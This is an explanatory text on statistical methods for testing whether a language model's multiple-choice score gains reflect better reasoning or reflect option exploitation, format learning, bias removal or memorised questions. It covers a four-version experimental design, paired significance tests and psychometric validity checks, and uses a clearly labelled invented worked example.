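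The new option also makes the questions harder in ways unrelated to memory. Six of the 16 models scored below 25% on the changed English MMLU questions, which is worse than guessing. They must have avoided "None of the other answers", perhaps because it is rarely right in ordinary tests.

Rejecting every other option is also harder than finding the best one. A model that correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, independently, would reject all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. In the original format, it could have been unsure about a wrong option and still preferred the right answer. Questions that ask for the "best" answer are harder still, since the best of the remaining options may look acceptable once the right one is gone. There is no human baseline for how much people's scores would drop with the same change.

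If "None of the other answers" appears in every question and is always right, a model that learned to choose it every time would score 100%. Raman and colleagues avoided this by using it to replace the right option in one question out of k and a wrong option in the rest, so that always choosing it scores no higher than guessing.

In their version, DeepSeek-R1-70B chose the replacement in 58% of questions where it was right and 6% where it was wrong. The model often picked a wrong answer when the right one was missing, but it didn't choose the phrase unduly often. With the questions hidden, reasoning models chose the replacement 56% of the time, although it was right in only a quarter of cases. Their written reasoning suggests that they often took the item for a trick question. Models evidently take hints from the phrase itself, so a tester who uses this method before and after training should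 check that the training data didn't contain similar options.

### Following the gap through a change

Most of the objections so far concern the size of the gap at one point in time. Free response may be harder, the grader may be too strict, and recognising may come more easily than producing. If these things stay the same while someone changes the model, they affect both measurements and largely cancel in the difference. For four options, the formula gives:

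change in E = change in choice score − ¾ × change in free score

Suppose a method raises the multiple-choice score from 60% to 66%. Before the change, the free score was 40% and E was 60 − 25 − 30 = 5 points. The meaning of the gain depends on the free score after the change.

| Free score after | Choice score after | E after | Change in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | 11 points | +6 points |
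| 44% | 66% | 8 points | +3 points |
| 48% | 66% | 5 points | 0 |

In the first row, the whole gain depends on the options, which is evidence against a reasoning gain. Recovery, stabilisation, format learning and option exploitation could all produce this result. PriDe, for example, would raise E whenever it raises the score, because it can't affect an answer written without letters. That rise in E would come from removing a bias, even though E is defined as exploitation.

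In the last row, the rise in the free score accounts for the whole multiple-choice gain. The free score has to rise by 8 points to explain a 6-point gain in multiple choice, because the model would already have guessed a quarter of the newly learned answers correctly. Either better reasoning or newly memorised facts could produce this pattern.

The change in E is also less sensitive to grader errors than E itself. If the grader marks one in ten correct free answers wrong, both before and after, the free scores in the last row would be 36% and 43.2% instead of 40% and 48%. Measured E would be 8 points before, which is 3 too high, and 8.6 after, so the change in E would be off by only 0.6 points.

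This protection fails if the method changes how the model writes. If training makes the replies clearer and the grader stops missing right answers, the free-response score rises from 36% to 40% although the model solves no more questions than before. This gain is also format learning, and people could detect it by grading a sample of replies from before and after training without knowing which are which.

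A high multiple-choice score causes a different error, because a model at 95% with the options has little room to rise. If its free-response score goes from 70% to 80% while its multiple-choice score stays at 95%, E falls from 17.5 to 10 points. The free-response gain may be real, but the fall in E doesn't show that the model has stopped using the options.

The training experiment by Liu and colleagues provides the scores for this comparison. Training on multiple choice alone left the open-question score unchanged, so E rose by the full multiple-choice gain of 5.5 points. Training in all four formats added 5.0 points on multiple choice and 7.6 on open questions. If the questions had four options, E fell by 0.7, so the gain on open questions, which this model had also been trained on, was large enough to account for the whole multiple-choice gain.

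Detecting a small change in E takes many questions, because the change is calculated from four scores, each with its own sampling error. In the table's example, with 1,000 questions and four independent samples, the 95% margin on the change in E would be about 5 points either way. That is barely small enough to distinguish the first row from the last, and too large to distinguish the middle row from either. Comparing the results question by question should narrow the margin.

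## An experiment that tells the explanations apart

Each test so far leaves at least two explanations possible. Running the tests together, on the same questions and with suitable comparison models, removes most of this ambiguity. Suppose a developer trains a model to choose the same option in every ordering, then claims that this reduces label bias and improves reasoning, citing fewer flips and a score that rose from 60% to 66%.

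### Four versions of one model

The experiment compares four versions of the model:

- the *original*
- the *treated* model, after the developer's full training
- an *ordinarily trained* model, after the same training without the debiasing part
- the original with *extra computation*, using as many tokens or passes per question as the treated model.

The ordinarily trained model should have the same questions, number of training steps and reward for correct answers as the treated model. If the treated model was trained with shuffled options, this one should be too. The difference between the two then comes from the debiasing, and the difference between the ordinarily trained model and the original comes from the rest of the training.

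Chance also affects training, so two runs of the same method can produce models with different scores. Testers should repeat both kinds of training several times. Adding test questions doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the scores of the same two models more precise.

Every version answers the same test items with the options in each of the four cyclic orderings, with labels it never saw in training (such as K, T, M and R), with only the options shown, and with only the question shown. Every version also answers newly written questions, with and without options.

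### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the treated model's gain. The last row lists the explanations that a test can't separate because they predict the same result.

| | Reordered options | Unseen labels | Options only | Free response | New questions with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Gain, fewer flips | Gain, if the fix covers new labels | Little change | No gain | Gain |
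| Stabilisation | Gain, fewer flips | Gain, if the fix covers new labels | Little change | No gain | Gain |
| Format learning | Gain, flips may not fall | Smaller gain | Little change | No gain | Gain |
| Option exploitation | Gain, flips may not fall | Gain | Gain | No gain | Gain, if the hints recur |
| Reasoning gain | Gain, fewer flips | Gain | Little change or a small gain | Gain | Gain |
| **Same prediction** | Recovery, stabilisation, reasoning gain; also format learning, option exploitation | Recovery, stabilisation; also option exploitation, reasoning gain | All except option exploitation | All except reasoning gain | Nearly all |

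Recovery and stabilisation make the same prediction on every test. To separate them, testers have to look at what the comparison model did on each question that improved. Recovery fits better if the comparison model rarely chose the right option but gave that option nearly the highest probability, while stabilisation fits better if it already chose the right option in most orderings.

Of the five explanations, only a reasoning gain predicts improvement in free response, but scores there could also rise because the model has memorised the answers or writes replies that the grader accepts more readily. New questions help rule out memorisation, and blind grading of a sample of replies helps rule out the grading problem. The new questions need a free-response version as well as a multiple-choice one, because multiple-choice results alone hardly separate the five explanations.

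### Writing new questions

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce new questions with reliable answers. A language model turns each existing problem into a question template, a generator that picks valid values, and a program that computes the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a template with n apples and k given away, and the program returns n − k. The template must reproduce the original answer when given the original numbers.

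The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.46% on the AIME 2024 problems to 70.25% on new versions of them. The models could have learned the old problems in training, or the new ones could be harder. To test this, Cheng and colleagues rewrote two other benchmarks in the same way. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, which is widely known but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely known. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't seem to lower scores, though these controls can't rule out that it made the AIME problems in particular somewhat harder.

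New questions don't always expose a problem. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) found that scores on a new test set closely matched those on SQuAD, a reading test that researchers had used for years. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on 1,205 newly commissioned problems that resembled GSM8K. The worst models lost 8%, while the leading ones lost little. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on modified versions of 89 programming tasks.

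In the four-version experiment, the treated model's lead on the new questions matters more than its score on them. All versions answer the same new questions, so if those questions are harder, all the versions are affected. If the treated model leads by 3 points on both the old and the new questions, memorised questions don't explain its lead, even if every score is 5 points lower on the new ones.

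Multiple-choice questions also need new wrong options, which may contain more or fewer hints than the old ones. Running the options-only test on the new set would show whether they do. The model that writes the questions should not be one of the models tested, since it may do better on its own questions. GPT-5 was both writer and test subject in the main AIME comparison, although Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models as writers.

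### Comparing the versions question by question

Suppose the ordinarily trained model scores 63% and the treated model 66% on 1,000 questions, each asked once.

| | Treated model right | Treated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained model right | 570 | 60 |
| Ordinarily trained model wrong | 90 | 280 |

The two models differ in correctness on 150 questions, or 15%, which split 90 to 60. *McNemar's test* uses only these questions to calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each question were equally likely to favor either model. In that case, the standard error of the difference between the two counts would be √150, or about 12.2 questions. The actual difference of 30 is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 1.4% of such experiments.

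Treating the two scores as independent samples would give a standard error of 2.1 points, so the same gain would be only 1.4 standard errors. The paired comparison is more precise because it removes the variation from questions that are easy for both models or hard for both.

When few answers change, an exact calculation is safer than this approximation. The software described in *evalci* (2026) uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 answers change.

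McNemar's test gives a p-value but no range for the size of the gain, which *resampling* provides. The tester draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester computes the gain on this set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Every model must be scored on the same drawn questions to keep the comparison paired, as in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025).

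Each draw must also keep all the orderings of a question together, because asking 1,000 questions in four orderings does not give 4,000 independent answers. Questions generated from the same template must stay together too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. He considers resampling unnecessary for simple comparisons, where a formula works just as well, but resampling is more useful here because the experiment combines several orderings and formats.

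### How many questions the experiment needs

A 3-point gain can be real and still not reach statistical significance. The number of questions needed to detect a gain 80% of the time, at the usual threshold of 0.05, is about:

questions ≈ 7.85 × (share of answers that change correctness − gain²) ÷ gain²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80%. If 15% of answers change correctness and the gain is 3 points, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,300 questions.

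| Questions | 3-point gain in standard errors | Chance of detecting it | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1.1 | 19% | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 69% | 3.4 points |
| 1,300 | 2.8 | 80% | 3.0 points |

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions, under slightly different assumptions. Smaller gains require many more questions. Detecting a 1-point gain would take nearly 12,000 if the share of changed answers stayed the same.

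Asking the same questions several times helps if the model's answers vary at random. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this random variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions and can't be reduced by repeating them.

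*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Many comparisons, and one between formats

Comparing the treated model with three other versions on seven scores gives 21 comparisons. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%.

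The tester should therefore choose a few main comparisons in advance and correct for their number. *Holm's method* sorts their p-values from smallest to largest. With four comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 4, the next below 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Comparisons that weren't chosen in advance can suggest what to test next.

One of the main comparisons should be between the gains in the two formats. Suppose the gain is 3 points with options (interval 0.6 to 5.4) and 2 points in free response (interval −0.4 to 4.4). Only the first gain is significant, but the two differ by just 1 point, which is poor evidence that the improvement depends on the options.

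The direct test calculates one number for each question:

format difference = gain with options − ¾ × gain in free response

The ¾ corrects for guessing among four options, as in the exploitation formula. The tester averages this number over all questions, then resamples the questions to get a confidence interval. If the interval lies above zero, the options account for part of the gain.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

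A test with too few questions will show no significant difference between almost any two models. On 198 questions, 18 gains and 12 losses amount to a 3-point improvement, but the exact p-value is 0.36. Someone who concludes from this that the models are equally good could be overlooking a gain as large as the developer claimed.

To show that two scores are practically equal, the tester must first decide how large a difference would matter. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than this margin and one to rule out a gain that large. Both tests succeed when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.3 to 1.3 shows practical equality, while an interval from −4 to 4 is inconclusive.

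Conversely, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, the difference between the languages was significant for four models under McNemar's test. These differences were at most 4.8 points, within the chosen margin of 10. That margin would be far too wide here, where the whole gain is 6 points.

### A worked case with invented numbers

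All numbers in this case are invented. The four versions answer 2,000 old questions and 1,000 new ones. Each question has four options and is clear enough to ask without them. When the options are shown, scores are averaged over their four cyclic orderings. Repeated training runs give similar results, so the intervals account only for variation from the choice of questions.

| Invented results (%) | Original | Extra computation | Ordinarily trained | Treated |
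|---|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 60.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| Flip rate | 30.0 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| With unseen labels | 59.0 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Options only | 38.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Free response | 45.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| New questions, with options | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| New questions, free response | 41.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 44.5 |

The raw gain is 6 points. Extra computation alone raises the original model's score by half a point, so it explains little of the gain. Ordinary training adds 3 points, which leaves 3 points for the debiasing part, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 4.2.

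The debiasing part also cuts the flip rate from 27% to 12%. Its 3-point gain remains with unseen labels, which is evidence against the model having learned a habit specific to A, B, C and D. The two trained models score the same when shown only the options, so there is no sign that either exploits the options more than the other.

In free response, the two trained models also score the same, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 1.5 points. After allowing for guessing, free-response scores would have to rise by 4 points for better reasoning to explain the whole 3-point gain. A rise of 1.5 points, the top of that interval, would explain only about 1.1 points of it. The format difference is 3.0 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5, so at least half of the gain from debiasing depends on the answer options.

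The results for each ordering help explain where the three-point gain comes from. Three points on 8,000 answers is 240 more correct answers. If 200 of those are on questions that the ordinarily trained model already got right in two or three of the four orderings, most of the gain is stabilisation, possibly with some recovery.

Ordinary training, by contrast, raises the free-response score by 4 points on the old questions and 3.5 on the new ones. On the new questions, the ordinarily trained model scores 3.0 points higher than the original model with extra computation (interval 0.9 to 5.1, p = 0.006). This result, the debiasing gain with options, and the format difference all remain significant after Holm's correction for four planned comparisons. In the fourth comparison, the two trained models' free-response scores are practically equal, within a margin of 2 points.

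The developer's claim is therefore partly right. The debiasing part makes answers steadier and adds about 3 points on multiple choice, but it doesn't improve reasoning enough to explain that gain. The ordinary training may have improved reasoning or taught facts that the new questions also require. To find out which, the tester could add questions that state all the necessary facts and require the model to combine them.

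### When the score is already close to 100%

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its model scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, which means it got about eight of the 198 questions wrong. As in the LSAT comparison, a significant result would need at least six corrected answers and no new mistakes. Some of those eight questions may also have a wrong or disputed answer key.

Position bias is also hard to detect when a model scores high. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which Tamba tested four commercial models with every possible ordering and could detect position bias only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%.

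Harder questions would give the experiment more room to detect changes. In the hardened version of VeRA, the model that writes the questions changes the calculation, for example by having Alice buy more apples after giving some away. The same model then picks the hardest of up to five candidates. On 14 problems from AIME 2024, hardening the questions lowered average accuracy from 84.91% to 58.57%. Hardened questions need more checking because there is no original answer to compare them with. Human experts accepted 75.4% of all hardened candidates before repairs and 95.1% after.

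Testers should choose the hard questions with a different model, or measure the original model's score again after choosing them. If they simply keep the questions the original model got wrong, its score can rise by chance. Suppose it has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and they keep the 50 it missed. It will get about 25 of those right on a second try, which looks like a large improvement although nothing has changed.

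### Whether the tests measure the same ability

The experiment assumes that a question with options and the same question without them test the same ability. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits, has methods for checking such assumptions. A *construct* is an ability or trait that can't be measured directly, and a test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure.

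*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains two requirements. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same construct agree with each other, and *discriminant validity* means that they agree less with tests of other constructs. For example, two mathematics tests should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from a history quiz.

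If a gain comes from better reasoning, it should appear on reasoning tests in different formats (convergent validity) and be larger there than on tests that need no reasoning, such as copying a label correctly (discriminant validity). *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports a gain that lacks convergent validity. Adding multiple-choice questions to a model's training data raised its scores on tests such as MMLU by more than 10 points, but its score on TriviaQA, where it writes its own answers, stayed the same.

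*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked both requirements for 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks, so the benchmarks did not clearly separate the two abilities. In a subset of benchmarks, sharing a scoring format (coefficient of 0.275) predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject (0.138). Agreement between two multiple-choice reasoning tests is therefore weak evidence that both measure reasoning.

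These correlations don't show that reasoning and knowledge always improve together when someone trains a single model. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so most benchmarks correlate. Kearns found that a standard statistical analysis of benchmark scores mostly picked up model size. The four-version experiment avoids much of this problem because all its versions have the same size and original training.

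### Questions that change more than expected

An average gain can also hide unusual effects of the treatment on individual questions. In psychometrics, a question shows *differential item functioning* when two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly.

The *Mantel–Haenszel method* compares test-takers with similar total scores to find such questions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied it to language models sorted into three ability bands. Suppose 16 of 20 treated models and 12 of 20 untreated models in one band answer a question correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 16/4 = 4 for treated models and 12/8 = 1.5 for untreated models, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The method combines these ratios across all bands. By the usual cut-offs in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), an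 odds ratio above about 1.9 is a large difference.

If the correct option was unusually long in most of the flagged questions, option exploitation would be a plausible cause. If the flagged questions all required the same fact, the treatment may have taught the model that fact. The flag only identifies questions to examine, and with hundreds of questions, some will be flagged by chance.

The method also cannot detect format learning that makes every question easier by the same amount. It matches models by their total scores, which removes any uniform advantage, so no question stands out.

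In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared translated benchmarks by choosing *anchor* questions whose relative difficulty varied little between languages. They used these to adjust for the overall difficulty of each language, then looked for other questions that had become easier or harder. A tester could compare answer formats in the same way, but if all the anchors benefit from format learning, the adjustment would hide that benefit too.

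Either approach needs many models. Dhar and colleagues used just over 100, while this experiment has four versions of one model. A developer would have to treat dozens of different models to learn much about individual questions from this analysis.

### Whether behaviour can establish comprehension

A critic may accept all the results of such an experiment and still deny that the model comprehends anything. A program with a large enough table of stored answers could pass any fixed set of tests, so passing them can't prove comprehension.

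New questions rule out the simplest version of this table, since it can't contain questions that nobody had written yet. But a model may have learned patterns that also cover the new questions. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that practice on a benchmark's problems can teach such patterns and raise the score without improving general reasoning. These patterns may still work when only the numbers in a problem change.

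Changes that move further from the original question are a stronger test. A tester could ask about a latch made of NAND gates, describe the circuit without naming it, or ask which wire to cut to stop it from storing a bit. The more of these questions a model answers correctly, the less plausible it is that the model relies on a pattern specific to one question. Patterns that worked for all of them would have to represent so much about how a latch behaves that it would be hard to say how having them differs from understanding the latch.

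Whether that is enough depends on what comprehension means. If it means being able to use knowledge in many new situations, further tests are relevant evidence, though never final proof. If it requires conscious experience or a connection to the physical world, no score on a written test can show whether a model has it. Examining the network's internals may reveal how it reaches an answer, as in the steering experiment by Du and colleagues, but people still have to decide which processes count as comprehension.

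The experiment tests a narrower claim, that the model has made a reasoning gain as defined here. That claim could turn out to be false, and it matters to anyone who wants to use the model, whatever they think about comprehension.
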